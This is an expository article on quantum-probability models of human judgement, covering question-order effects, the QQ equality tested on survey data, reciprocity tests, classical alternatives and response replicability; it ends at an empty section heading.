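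Experimenters can test for interference by asking one group only the target question and another group both questions. Tull and Ozawa discuss an experiment in which participants saw pictures of faces and decided whether to attack or withdraw. In one condition, they first categorised each face as a "good guy" or a "bad guy". For narrow faces, participants attacked 41% of the time after answering "good" and 63% of the time after answering "bad", or 59% overall. Without categorising, they attacked 69% of the time. A weighted average of 41% and 63% cannot exceed 63%, so the discrepancy does not depend on how many faces participants called good.

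Interference always implies an order effect. Suppose that each pair of answers had the same probability in both orders. Then the total probability of an answer to B would be the same whether B came first or second. When B comes first, a later question cannot affect its answer, so this total is the probability of the answer when B is asked alone. There would therefore be no interference.

### Conditional probabilities that are the same in both directions

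The inner products ⟨B|A⟩ and ⟨A|B⟩ have the same absolute value, so rank-one projectors give p(B | A) = p(A | B). In classical probability, these two conditional probabilities usually differ. If 20 of 100 people own a dog, 50 have a garden and 15 have both, the probability that a dog owner has a garden is 15/20 = 0.75, while the probability that someone with a garden owns a dog is 15/50 = 0.30. Yukalov notes that the reverse holds for joint probabilities, which are symmetric in the classical case but not for rank-one projectors.

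The symmetry constrains the whole table of conditional probabilities. Put the answers to A in the columns and the answers to B in the rows. Each column adds up to 1, because a person who has answered A must then give some answer to B. This also holds classically. In the quantum model each row adds up to 1 as well:

Σₙ |⟨B|Aₙ⟩|² = ⟨B| ΣₙP(Aₙ) |B⟩ = ⟨B|B⟩ = 1.

With two yes-or-no questions, the table then has only one free number, c, which fills two diagonally opposite cells, while 1 − c fills the other two. So people who say they feel lucky must take the gamble exactly as often as people who say they do not feel lucky decline it. There is no obvious psychological reason to expect this.

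In the face experiment, the probabilities of attacking after "good" and after "bad" are 0.41 and 0.63 for narrow faces, which add up to 1.04, and 0.35 and 0.52 for wide faces, which add up to only 0.87. Tull and Ozawa conclude that the narrow-face data roughly satisfy the condition, but that no model with rank-one projectors for both questions can reproduce the wide-face data.

The symmetry also requires the second question to follow immediately. If the person deliberates in between, Yukalov inserts a unitary operator U, which changes the direction of vectors while preserving their lengths and the angles between them. The conditional probability becomes |⟨B|U|A⟩|², which may differ from |⟨A|U|B⟩|². For example, suppose deliberation rotates the state by 45 degrees anticlockwise. A person who has said they feel lucky then always declines the gamble, but a person who has taken the gamble always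 says they feel lucky. If deliberation acts as a unitary operator, the rows and columns still add up to 1, so testing these sums is more robust to a delay than testing symmetry.

### Questions that share a joint distribution

If P_A and P_B commute, the sequential probability simplifies:

Tr(P_A ρ P_A P_B) = Tr(ρ P_A P_B P_A) = Tr(ρ P_A P_B).

If P_A and P_B commute, the result is the same in either order, and the product P_A P_B is itself a projector, for the joint answer "A and B". If every answer to one question commutes with every answer to the other, the projectors for the joint answers are orthogonal and add up to the identity. The two questions then act like a single choice among pairs of answers, with an ordinary joint distribution. Summing the joint probabilities over the answers to A gives Tr(ρP_B), the probability of B when A isn't asked, so there is no interference.

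Tull and Ozawa prove that projective questions have no order effect in any state exactly when their projectors commute. The less obvious half of the proof, that questions with no order effect must have commuting projectors, starts with a state |ψ⟩ that is certain to give answer A. If order makes no difference, the probability of A and then B, ‖P_B|ψ⟩‖², must equal the probability of B and then A, ‖P_A P_B|ψ⟩‖². Projecting P_B|ψ⟩ onto the subspace for A therefore does not shorten it, so it already lies in that subspace. This holds for every state that is certain to give A, so P_B P_A = P_A P_B P_A. The right-hand side is self-adjoint, so P_B P_A equals its own adjoint, P_A P_B.

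In the fruit and holiday example, the two questions had only rank-one answers in a plane, so they could commute only if they shared the same axes. The same is true in any number of dimensions. The |A⟩ vectors span the space, so each |B⟩ has a nonzero inner product with at least one |A⟩. The projectors onto these two vectors commute only if the vectors lie on the same line.

Yukalov's 2021 article overlooks part of this. He argues that if two rank-one projectors commute, the joint probability is symmetric, so

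|⟨B|A⟩|² p(A) = |⟨A|B⟩|² p(B),

and he concludes that p(A) = p(B). This step divides by |⟨A|B⟩|², which is zero for orthogonal vectors. The apple and the banana have commuting projectors, but the person in the earlier fruit example takes them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. The conclusion holds only when the two vectors lie on the same line, and then A and B are the same alternative. Yukalov also takes the result to mean that commuting questions have symmetric conditional probabilities, unlike classical ones. That is a consequence of using rank-one projectors, and larger projectors remove it.

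Questions whose answers can occur in any combination therefore need larger projectors. Wang and Busemeyer (2015), in *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, describe the construction for two questions from an American poll, whether Bill Clinton is honest and whether Al Gore is honest. Each of the four axes stands for a pair of answers:

| Axis | Clinton honest? | Gore honest? | Example probability |
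|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 0.1 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 0.2 |
| 4 | No | No | 0.2 |

"Yes" to Clinton is a rank-two diagonal projector with entries 1, 1, 0, 0 on its diagonal, and "yes" to Gore is one with entries 1, 0, 1, 0. The two projectors commute because they are both diagonal. Their product has diagonal entries 1, 0, 0, 0 and is the projector for "yes" to both.

With the example probabilities, the state is (√0.5, √0.1, √0.2, √0.2). The probability of "yes" is 0.6 for Clinton, 0.7 for Gore and 0.5 for both, in either order. The conditional probabilities are 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for Gore given Clinton and 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for Clinton given Gore, so they again differ, as in the classical model. A "yes" to Clinton also no longer erases what the person thought about Gore. The new state is (0.91, 0.41, 0, 0), and its two nonzero components are in the same ratio as before.

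This four-dimensional space is the tensor product of two planes, one for each question. The tensor product of the vectors (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) is (a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₁, a₂b₂). The projector for Clinton is P ⊗ 1, which acts on the first plane and leaves the second unchanged, and the projector for Gore is 1 ⊗ Q. Operators of these two forms always commute. If the state is a tensor product of one vector from each plane, the answers are statistically independent. The state in the table is not such a product, since 0.6 × 0.7 is 0.42 rather than 0.5.

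Three dimensions are enough if one combination of answers is impossible. For example, "Do you have a pet?" and "Do you have a dog?" need one axis each for people with a dog, people with only other pets and people with no pets. The projectors for "yes" are diagonal matrices, with entries 1, 1, 0 for the pet question and 1, 0, 0 for the dog question. They commute, even though the space is not built as a tensor product.

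Yukalov's 2023 review likewise uses a tensor product to recover the classical symmetries for two simultaneous measurements. He adds that applying this to a person deciding two things at once requires either different parts of the brain working simultaneously or rapid switching between the decisions. But commuting projectors give the same joint distribution when the person answers one question after the other, so the mathematics requires neither.

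### The failure of the distributive law

In classical logic, the distributive law makes "the person feels lucky, and either takes the gamble or declines it" equivalent to "the person feels lucky and takes the gamble, or feels lucky and declines it". In quantum logic, "and" is the intersection of two subspaces, and "or" is the smallest subspace that contains both. *Nondistributivity of human logic and violation of response replicability effect* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2022) describes how the distributive law fails under these definitions.

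The lines for taking and declining the gamble span the whole plane, so the first statement corresponds to the intersection of the diagonal |Ay⟩ with the plane, which is the diagonal itself. In the second statement, "feels lucky and takes the gamble" and "feels lucky and declines" each contain only the zero vector, because the diagonal meets each axis only at the origin. Combining them with "or" still gives only the zero vector. A person who is certain to feel lucky therefore satisfies the first statement, but no state satisfies the second.

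Ozawa and Khrennikov give a theorem, originally due to Garrett Birkhoff and von Neumann, that links this failure to whether order matters. For two projectors and their negations, the distributive law holds exactly when the projectors commute. This happens exactly when the four intersections ("yes" to both questions, "no" to both, and the two mixed pairs) together span the space. In the Clinton and Gore model, the intersections are the four axes, so they span the space. In the plane, each intersection contains only the zero vector, so they do not.

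Yukalov's 2023 review illustrates the same failure with a particle's spin measured along perpendicular directions. He calls two events "orthogonal" whenever their conjunction is impossible, which is a weaker condition than having orthogonal projectors. In the example above, the diagonal meets each axis only at the origin, but it is at 45 degrees to both. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both axes.

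Yukalov also describes conjunction as depending on order, whereas Ozawa and Khrennikov point out that the intersection of two subspaces is the same in either order. Order effects come from projecting onto one subspace and then the other, not from taking their intersection. In the worked example, "says they feel lucky, then takes the gamble" has probability 0.48, while "feels lucky and takes the gamble", as an intersection, has probability 0 in every state. The zero means that no state makes both answers certain, not that nobody who feels lucky ever gambles. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* makes a similar distinction, noting that the sequential probability is well defined even where the classical conjunction is not.

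### What non-commutation would mean psychologically

Wang and Busemeyer interpret a change of axes as a change of viewpoint. On this account, people often have no answer in memory and construct one when asked. The first answer then becomes part of the context for the second. A person who has just reached a definite view of Clinton must be uncertain about Gore, and answering the question about Gore makes the view of Clinton uncertain again. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, treat this renewed uncertainty as a basic prediction of the theory.

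Wang and Busemeyer also suggest that people might think this way because it requires fewer dimensions. Giving every combination of answers its own axis takes 2ⁿ dimensions for n yes-or-no questions, or 1,024 for ten questions, whereas non-commuting questions can all share one plane. Pothos and Busemeyer similarly propose that people reason classically within small groups of compatible questions and make apparent errors only across groups. This is plausible as an account of limited mental capacity, but the number of dimensions is not a measure of mental effort, and the brain may store a joint distribution more economically.

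If the account is right, order effects should weaken as people become familiar with a combination of questions and learn to represent the answers jointly. Wang and Busemeyer cite field experiments from the 1988 and 1992 American presidential campaigns, in which order effects on opinions about issues shrank as the election approached. The finding fits their account, but it would also fit a simpler one in which voters had made up their minds and no longer constructed answers on the spot.

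They also describe questions with nearly aligned axes as less incompatible, because the order effects are smaller. Aligning the axes is different from learning a joint representation. If the "yes" vectors for Clinton and Gore are only 10 degrees apart, a person who says "yes" to one says "yes" to the other with probability cos²(10°) = 0.97, so the two opinions are almost identical. Representing a person who can confidently trust one politician and distrust the other requires extra dimensions, which rotating the axes within the plane cannot add.

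A modeller also has to decide which questions do not commute. Ozawa and Khrennikov point out that physicists can derive this from theory for quantities such as position and momentum, whereas psychologists have no comparable theory. Wang and Busemeyer accept that, for now, researchers can only guess and then test their guesses by looking for order effects or interference.

Such tests can count against a guess, but an order effect alone does not show that a person's questions correspond to non-commuting projectors. Tull and Ozawa describe a classical model with two mental states, "yes" and "no". One question reports the state and leaves it unchanged, and the other reports it and then reverses it. Starting from "yes", the person answers "yes" twice if the reversing question comes second, but "yes" and then "no" if it comes first. *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements*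 describes the general classical approach, which defines each event by its place in the sequence as well as by the answer, so that "A first, then B" and "B first, then A" are different events. *Operational Noncommutativity in Sequential Metacognitive Judgments* (2026) treats whether order effects exist and whether they are genuinely non-commutative as separate questions. Evidence for projectors specifically must come from the pattern of the order effects, such as symmetric conditional probabilities or the QQ equality, under which the two answers disagree equally often in both orders.

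## Checking the model against question-order data

The QQ equality, short for "quantum question", is a more specific test of the projector model than an order effect alone. Researchers ask two groups the same pair of yes-or-no questions in opposite orders. If projectors represent the answers, the proportion of people who give one "yes" and one "no" must be the same in both groups, even if the order changes how many people say "yes" to each question.

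### Deriving the QQ equality

Let P be the projector for "yes" to question A and Q the projector for "yes" to question B. The projectors for "no" are then 1 − P and 1 − Q. When A comes first, a person says "yes" twice with probability Tr(ρPQP) and "no" twice with probability Tr(ρ(1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P)). The two answers therefore agree with probability Tr(ρS), where

S = PQP + (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P).

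Because 1 − P is a projector, its square is 1 − P, so the second term equals

(1 − P) − (1 − P)Q(1 − P) = 1 − P − Q + PQ + QP − PQP.

Adding the first term cancels PQP and leaves

S = 1 − P − Q + PQ + QP.

Asking B first swaps P and Q, which does not change S, so the answers agree equally often in both orders. They disagree with probability Tr(ρ(P − Q)²) in either order, because 1 − S = P + Q − PQ − QP = (P − Q)².

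In the example about luck and the gamble, the two answers differ with probability 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50 when the luck question comes first and 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50 when the gamble question comes first. The sum stays the same even though the individual probabilities change a great deal.

Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, proposed the equality as a test of human judgement. Gerd Niestegge had derived the same identity in 2008 while studying the axioms of quantum theory. The equality appeals to psychologists mainly because it has no parameters to fit. The proof holds for any state, any number of dimensions, and projectors of any rank at any angle to each other, so researchers do not have to estimate any of these. They only count how many people in each group answered the two questions differently. The two groups produce eight proportions,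 but only six are free because each group's proportions add up to 1, and the equality reduces the number to five.

The equality also holds when people have different states and projectors, because it holds for each person and therefore for the average. The two groups only need the same mix of people, which random assignment provides up to sampling error.

The proof assumes that only the first answer changes the state before the second question. Deliberation violates this assumption in the earlier example, where it rotates the state by 45 degrees. The two answers then always differ when the luck question comes first and always agree when the gamble question comes first, so the equality fails completely.

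### The Clinton–Gore poll

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought that President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Vice President Al Gore. Half of them heard the question about Clinton first. Wang and Busemeyer take the results from a review of order effects by David Moore:

| | Rated honest when asked about first | Rated honest when asked about second |
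|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore led by 18 points when each man came first, but by only 3 points when each came second. The full tables of answers cover only the people who said "yes" or "no" to both questions, so the ratings they imply are slightly higher:

| Answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
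| Clinton honest, Gore not | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| Gore honest, Clinton not | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| Neither honest | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |
| The two answers differ | 0.2214 | 0.2246 |

Asking about Gore first raised the proportion who trusted both men by 7 percentage points and lowered the proportion who trusted neither by almost 8. The proportion who trusted only one hardly changed, from 0.221 to 0.225.

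A match this close is partly luck. With about 440 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 percentage points, so the poll could easily miss a true difference of four or five points.

A 1996 Gallup poll is a harder test of the equality because the share of people giving each pair of differing answers changed with the question order. Gallup asked people whether only a few, many or almost all white people dislike black people, and asked the same question about black people's dislike of white people. Counting "many" and "almost all" as "yes", 1.7% said "yes" about white people and "no" about black people when the question about white people came first, compared with 13.8% when it came second. The share giving the opposite answers fell from 16.1% to 6.0%. These changes nearly cancel, so the total share whose two answers differed was 17.9% in the first order and 19.8%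 in the second.

The equality fails in a 1999 poll about the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson. Gallup asked whether each should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, and 34% of people gave different answers for the two players when Rose came first, and 19% did when Jackson came first. Wang and Busemeyer argue that their model should fail here. Before each question, the interviewer explained that the player was ineligible because of charges related to gambling or fixing games. The proof assumes that a person's state doesn't change between the two answers, but this information may have changed it. The explanation is reasonable, but Wang and Busemeyer offered it more than a decade after the poll. Similar explanations could excuse almost any failure unless researchers decide in advance which surveys meet the assumption.

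The equality does not determine which way the ratings move. For that, Wang and Busemeyer use an index h, which measures how similar the state's projections onto the two "yes" subspaces are. In their model, the change in Clinton's rating when he comes second is

2p(Gore yes, then Clinton yes) − 2h√(p(Clinton yes) p(Gore yes)),

where the probabilities under the square root are for questions asked first. The same h appears in the formula for Gore. The poll gives 0.840 from Clinton's ratings and 0.842 from Gore's. This is not further evidence for the model, because the two values of h are equal exactly when the QQ equality holds. Researchers also have to calculate h from the answers, so the model describes the direction of the order effect after the fact rather than predicting it.

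### The 72 datasets

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the equality on two laboratory experiments and 70 nationally representative American surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants. They report strong support for the equality. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues reanalysed the same data and describe it as verified in all 72 cases. A single survey could miss a gap of several points, so the evidence comes mainly from the number of datasets.

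However, two pairs of questions account for 41 of the 72 datasets. According to Boyer-Kassem and colleagues, 66 of the surveys came from the Pew Research Center between 2001 and 2011. Of these, 26 asked whether people approved of the president and whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country, and another 15 asked about the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. The collection includes the Clinton–Gore poll but not the Rose–Jackson one. The equality also holds trivially wherever order has no effect, because the two tables of answers are then the same.

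Researchers have since applied the test to other kinds of judgement. Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025), in *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, cite data in which people's aesthetic responses to literature violate the equality, and conclude that projectors with the usual state reduction cannot describe those responses. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tried the test on a small language model. For 17 of the 18 pairs of questions, the model gave most of its answers with near certainty, so the results are weak evidence about how it produces them.

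### A stricter test for rank-one projectors

If every answer has a rank-one projector, the data must satisfy more than the QQ equality. From the symmetry of rank-one conditional probabilities, Boyer-Kassem and colleagues derive what they call the Grand Reciprocity equations:

p(B yes | A yes) = p(A yes | B yes) = p(B no | A no) = p(A no | B no).

Each of the four terms is the probability that a person's second answer matches the first, which is written after the bar. If their common value is c, a proportion 1 − c of people give two different answers, whichever question is asked first. The reciprocity equations therefore imply the QQ equality.

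The Clinton–Gore poll shows that the converse is false. Dividing the entries in its table gives these probabilities:

| First answer | Probability of the same answer about the other man |
|---|---|
| Clinton is honest | 0.92 |
| Gore is honest | 0.74 |
| Clinton is not honest | 0.62 |
| Gore is not honest | 0.89 |

A rank-one model, whose only free parameter is an angle, requires all four numbers to be equal. They differ by far too much for the model to fit.

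Boyer-Kassem and colleagues compared the four probabilities in pairs, making six comparisons for each of the 72 datasets. They applied a conservative correction for multiple testing and counted a dataset as failing if any comparison showed a significant difference. Sixty-five of the 72 failed, and the median dataset failed four of the six comparisons. The other seven show no order effect, so a classical model describes them equally well. Small samples tended to produce fewer failures, so some of the seven might fail in a larger survey.

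Defenders of the quantum model can reply that these equations apply only to rank-one projectors. Wang and Busemeyer had already pointed out that the symmetry does not hold between larger subspaces, and that their model allows subspaces of any size. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues accept this and note that most of the field had treated rank-one models as illustrations. One exception is a model of how people perceive ambiguous pictures, which Elio Conte and colleagues had proposed only in rank-one form. That model failed one of the six comparisons, although the two groups had only 52 and 64 students.

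Boyer-Kassem and colleagues nevertheless argue that the failure of a smaller model is not enough reason to add dimensions. In physics, a symmetry usually explains why several directions share one measured value, and an experimenter can separate them, for example with a magnetic field. They ask psychologists for a comparable reason and for new predictions that would test the larger model. This request is fair because the QQ equality holds for projectors of every rank, so it cannot be used to choose the rank.

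Differences between people may be such a reason. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that because the reciprocity equations hold for every individual, they also hold for a whole population, even if each person has their own axes. Their argument gives everyone's conditional probabilities equal weight. A survey does not weight people equally, because those who said "yes" first are not a representative sample of everyone.

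Suppose a population has two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 90 people say "yes" to A, and everyone gives the same answer to B as to A. In the second, 10 people say "yes" to A, and the axes are 45 degrees apart, so half of the people who gave each answer to A give the same answer to B. Each group satisfies the equations separately, but the combined data do not. In the combined data, 95 of the 100 people who said "yes" to A also say "yes" to B, but only 55 of the 100 who said "no" to A also say "no" to B.

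Combining the groups in one model gives each group its own dimensions, so each answer gets a projector of rank two. The survey results therefore rule out a single pair of rank-one questions shared by everyone, but not rank-one questions whose angle varies from person to person. Repeated data from the same people would be needed to tell whether the angle varies between people or each individual needs larger projectors.

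### What passing the QQ test proves

If the data violate the QQ equality, and nothing else changed the state between the questions, then projectors of any rank are ruled out. Satisfying the equality shows only that the data are compatible with projectors. The title of Wang and colleagues' article says that order effects reveal the "quantum nature" of human judgements, but that conclusion also requires that classical models do not explain the equality.

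Wang and Busemeyer defend this premise for two general classes of model: Bayesian models that include the order of the questions in the definition of each event, and Markov models, in which the probability of the next mental state depends only on the present one. Neither class requires people to give different answers to the two questions equally often in both orders. If a model of either kind were true, the pattern in the surveys would be a coincidence. This argument does not cover more specific classical models, some of which do imply the equality.

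Kang gives a simple example. A person answers the first question in the ordinary way. With some fixed probability, the person repeats that answer to the second question, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Suppose that the first-position "yes" rates are 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, and that the repetition rate is 0.4. When A comes first, the proportion who say "yes" to B is

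0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62.

When B comes first, the proportion who say "yes" to A is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58. The ratings thus move from 0.5 to 0.58 and from 0.7 to 0.62, much as Clinton's rose from 50% to 57% and Gore's fell from 68% to 60%. The full set of probabilities is:

| Answers | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| A yes, B no | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| A no, B yes | 0.21 | 0.21 |
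| No to both | 0.29 | 0.21 |

In both orders, 30% of people give two different answers. Only people who do not repeat themselves can give different answers, and their two answers are independent, so the probability of "yes" to A and "no" to B is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09 whichever question comes first. The same reasoning works for any ratings and any repetition rate, so this model also satisfies the QQ equality with no fitted parameters.

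The model also violates the reciprocity equations. The second answer matches the first with probability 0.82 after a "yes" to A, but only 0.58 after a "no". Like the model, most of the 72 datasets pass the QQ test and fail the reciprocity test, so this combination alone does not favour larger projectors over a classical model.

Repetition also predicts that each rating should move towards the other by the repetition rate times the gap between them, here 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Surveys with larger gaps should therefore show larger order effects, but this prediction does not fit people well. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues checked it in the supplement to their 2014 article and found a correlation of only 0.04.

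The poll on racial hostility is also hard to reconcile with the model. The proportion who said that many white people dislike black people rose from 42% to 54% when that question came second, and the proportion who said that many black people dislike white people rose from 46% to 56% when that one did. Repetition can raise one proportion only by lowering the other by the same amount. It also requires each disagreeing combination of answers to have the same probability in both orders, but in this poll one rose from 1.7% to 13.8%.

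David Kellen, Henrik Singmann and William Batchelder responded to the challenge to find a better classical explanation in *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments* (2018). They discuss repeat-choice models for which the QQ equality is either a parameter-free prediction or very likely before any data are seen. They report that these models account for the survey results about as well as the quantum model does. They also object to Wang and colleagues' pooling of everyone's answers, because pooling assumes that all respondents are alike and can lead researchers to wrongly reject some classical models.

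Kang's model shows how pooling can mislead. Suppose that half of a population repeats its first answer 80% of the time and has first-position ratings of 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. The other half never repeats its first answer and has ratings of 0.1 and 0.5. Both questions have an average rating of 0.5, so there is no gap for repetition to close. Yet A's average falls to 0.34 when it comes second, and B's rises to 0.66. A low correlation between gaps and order effects is therefore weak evidence against repetition if people differ this much. The poll on racial hostility remains a problem, because repetition must move the two ratings by equal amounts in opposite directions in every group, and therefore in the average.

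Other classical models can allow both ratings to rise. According to Kang, the supplement also considers an anchoring model, in which people adjust their second answer from the first, and this model satisfies the QQ equality only if the bias is the same in both orders. Nothing in the model makes the two biases equal, so its supporters have to assume they are in order to get the QQ equality, which follows automatically from projectors.

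Approximate agreement is easier to explain. Suppose people in Kang's example repeat a "yes" 50% of the time but a "no" 30% of the time. Then 32% of people give different answers to the two questions when A comes first, and 28% do when B comes first. This violates the equality, but a poll the size of the Clinton–Gore one usually wouldn't detect the difference.

Tull and Ozawa prove that for any data of this kind, some classical model fits, so the useful comparison is between models that predict the equality in advance. *From quantum semantic states to quantum semantic dynamics* (2026), a paper on literary interpretation, therefore uses the equality to check its own quantum model rather than as general evidence that a process is non-classical.

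## When repeated answers rule out projectors

In the surveys discussed so far, each person answered each of two questions once. A further test is to ask the first question again at the end. If the projectors don't commute, the theory predicts that some people will change their answer.

### Asking a question again

*Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments that a model should explain together. In an A–A experiment, people answer the same question twice in a row. In an order experiment, two groups answer questions A and B in opposite orders. In an A–B–A experiment, people answer A, then B, then A again.

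Response replicability means that people always repeat their first answer, both in the A–A experiment and in the A–B–A experiment, and that the same holds with A and B swapped. If a and a′ are two different answers to A, this requires

p(a, then a′) = 0 and p(a, then b, then a′) = 0

for every answer b to B.

Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues argue in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) that many opinions are replicable, so someone who has just called Bill Clinton honest should call him honest again after rating Al Gore. They allow for exceptions. A person who wants a chocolate bar may refuse it after a question about losing weight, but the question should not change whether the person likes chocolate. Yet opinions that seem stable also show order effects. The paper's preprint gives the example of Newt Gingrich, whose honesty rating fell from 41% to 33% when people rated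 Bob Dole first.

Non-commuting projectors fit the A–A and order experiments, but not perfect repetition in the A–B–A experiment. In the earlier example, they give a probability of only 0.5 that a person who says they feel lucky and then answers the question about the gamble will say "yes" to luck again.

### The impossibility proof

Tull and Ozawa prove that this problem affects all non-commuting projectors. Let P be the projector for an answer to A, Q the projector for an answer to B, and |ψ⟩ the starting state. The probability of giving these two answers in turn is ‖QP|ψ⟩‖². The probability of then repeating the first answer as well is ‖PQP|ψ⟩‖², and replicability requires the two to be equal. By Pythagoras's theorem,

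‖QP|ψ⟩‖² = ‖PQP|ψ⟩‖² + ‖(1 − P)QP|ψ⟩‖².

The last term, the probability of changing the answer, must therefore be zero. If this holds for every state, then (1 − P)QP = 0, so QP = PQP. As in the earlier proof about order effects, it follows that the projectors commute, so the order of the questions has no effect.

Khrennikov and colleagues assume only that replicability survives small changes to the starting state, so their argument holds even if people's states do not cover the whole space. This assumption is enough because two matrices that act identically on every vector in a small ball are equal. Busemeyer and colleagues cite a stronger result by Ozawa and Khrennikov, which shows that a projector model cannot combine replicability with an order effect even in a single state.

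Modeling deliberation between questions doesn't help either. Khrennikov and colleagues represent deliberation by a unitary operator and prove that, if people always repeat their answers in the A–A experiment, this operator must commute with A's projectors, so it doesn't change the probabilities of the answers to A.

### Uncertain answers and POVMs

Some judgements vary even when the same question comes twice in a row. A positive operator-valued measure, or POVM, can represent them. It replaces the projectors with operators M that have no negative eigenvalues and add up to the identity, but need not satisfy M² = M. The probability of an answer is Tr(ρM), and the standard rule for the new state is

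ρ′ = √M ρ √M / Tr(ρM),

where √M is the positive operator whose square is M. A projector is its own square root, so for projectors this is ordinary state reduction.

Suppose a person reports a leaning towards or against a gamble, but with a 10% chance of reporting the wrong one. "Yes" then has the diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.1, and "no" has the one with entries 0.1 and 0.9. For the state (0.8, 0.6), the probability of "yes" is

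0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.612.

After a "yes", the squared components of the state change from 0.64 and 0.36 to 0.576/0.612 = 0.941 and 0.036/0.612 = 0.059. The probability of a second "yes" is therefore 0.9 × 0.941 + 0.1 × 0.059 = 0.853, which is higher than the 0.612 for the first "yes" but still short of certainty. By the same calculation, a person who says "no" repeats it with probability 0.768.

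Repeating a question suits experiments on perception, in which people cannot tell whether they have seen exactly the same stimulus before. In a 1962 study by Atkinson, Carterette and Kinchla, 24 observers saw two patches of light and said which one contained a faint extra signal. According to the figures in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, they answered "left" 65% of the time when the signal was on the left. When they had just answered "left" to the same stimulus, they did so again 73% of the time, far below the 100% that replicability requires.

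The standard rule also predicts that people will switch from "yes" to "no" as often as from "no" to "yes", because both probabilities equal Tr(ρM(1 − M)), which is 0.09 in the gamble example. The rule fits only roughly when the signal is on the left, where observers switched from "left" to "right" about 18% of the time on average and from "right" to "left" about 22%.

POVMs cannot solve the problem of opinions that people always repeat. Under the standard rule, which uses √M to update the state after an answer, the probability of giving that answer twice in a row is Tr(ρM²). If people always repeat the answer, this must equal Tr(ρM), the probability of giving it once, for every state, so M² = M and M is a projector. Khrennikov and colleagues prove the same for a wider set of rules, in which any matrix K with K†K = M can replace √M (K† is the transpose of K with every entry replaced by its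 complex conjugate). A POVM that passes the A–A test is therefore a set of projectors, and the impossibility proof still applies.

### How often people keep their answers

The objection depends on how reliably people repeat their answers, and there is little evidence about this. *Quantum Cognition Beyond Hilbert Space I* (2016) described replicability as not yet clearly confirmed by experiment. In 2025, Busemeyer and colleagues found very little evidence even for the common assumption that everyone repeats an answer in the A–A experiment.

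In 2017, Busemeyer and Wang published an A–B–A experiment with 325 people recruited online in the United States. They used 12 pairs of questions that had shown order effects in earlier research. In one pair, participants rated their approval of President Obama, then their satisfaction with how things were going in the country, and then their approval of Obama again.

Participants answered on sliders from 0 to 100. To make their first two answers harder to remember, they also memorised a three-digit number with each. The final question reminded them that they had just thought about the other issue and asked for their opinion "AT THIS MOMENT".

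For each participant, Busemeyer and Wang calculated the standard deviation of the changes between the two answers to A across the 12 pairs. It averaged about 10 points, with a quarter of participants below 3.5 and a quarter above 15. The two answers to A matched more closely in pairs where the answers to A and B were more similar. The correlation between these two measures of similarity across the 12 pairs was 0.86, and a positive correlation was expected from their quantum model.

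The ratings moved, but these results do not show how many people would have changed a "yes" to a "no". Some of the movement may come from imprecise use of the slider. Busemeyer and Wang did not run an A–A condition, partly because the two answers would have been closer together in time. Without that condition, the experiment cannot separate the effect of question B from ordinary variation. The wording of the final question also encouraged people to reconsider, which Busemeyer and colleagues acknowledge makes the results controversial.

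But projector models do not necessarily predict many reversals. Busemeyer and Wang's model has 99 dimensions, divided among the points of a rating scale. Even with the largest difference between A and B they considered, it predicts that only 10% of people switch from one side of the scale to the other.

A much lower rate is enough to explain the Clinton–Gore poll. Consider a four-dimensional model made of two planes. In the first, the "yes" vectors for Clinton and Gore are 6 degrees apart. The state has 78.2% of its squared length in this plane, where it points 37.5 degrees from "yes" to Clinton and 31.5 degrees from "yes" to Gore. In the second plane, "yes" to Clinton is 6 degrees from "no" to Gore, and the state points 64.7 degrees from the former and 70.7 degrees from the latter. The model gives these probabilities:

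| Answers | Clinton first: poll | Clinton first: model | Gore first: poll | Gore first: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.490 | 0.487 | 0.563 | 0.564 |
| Only Clinton honest | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Only Gore honest | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.199 | 0.198 |
| Neither honest | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.213 | 0.211 |

In each plane, an answer about one man leads to the nearby answer about the other with probability cos²(6°) = 0.989. A person asked about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again therefore gives the same answer about Clinton both times with probability 0.989² + 0.011² = 0.978. About 2% of people change their answer, even though question order shifts the share who trust both men by 7 percentage points. For small angles, the order effect is proportional to the angle, while the rate of reversals is proportional to its square.

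The angles in this model come from fitting the poll, so the close match is not evidence that the model is right. It does show that the objection holds only if people repeat their answers almost perfectly. Occasional slips alone could produce a 2% reversal rate, so a useful experiment would need a large sample and an A–A control group.

### Changing the rule for the new state

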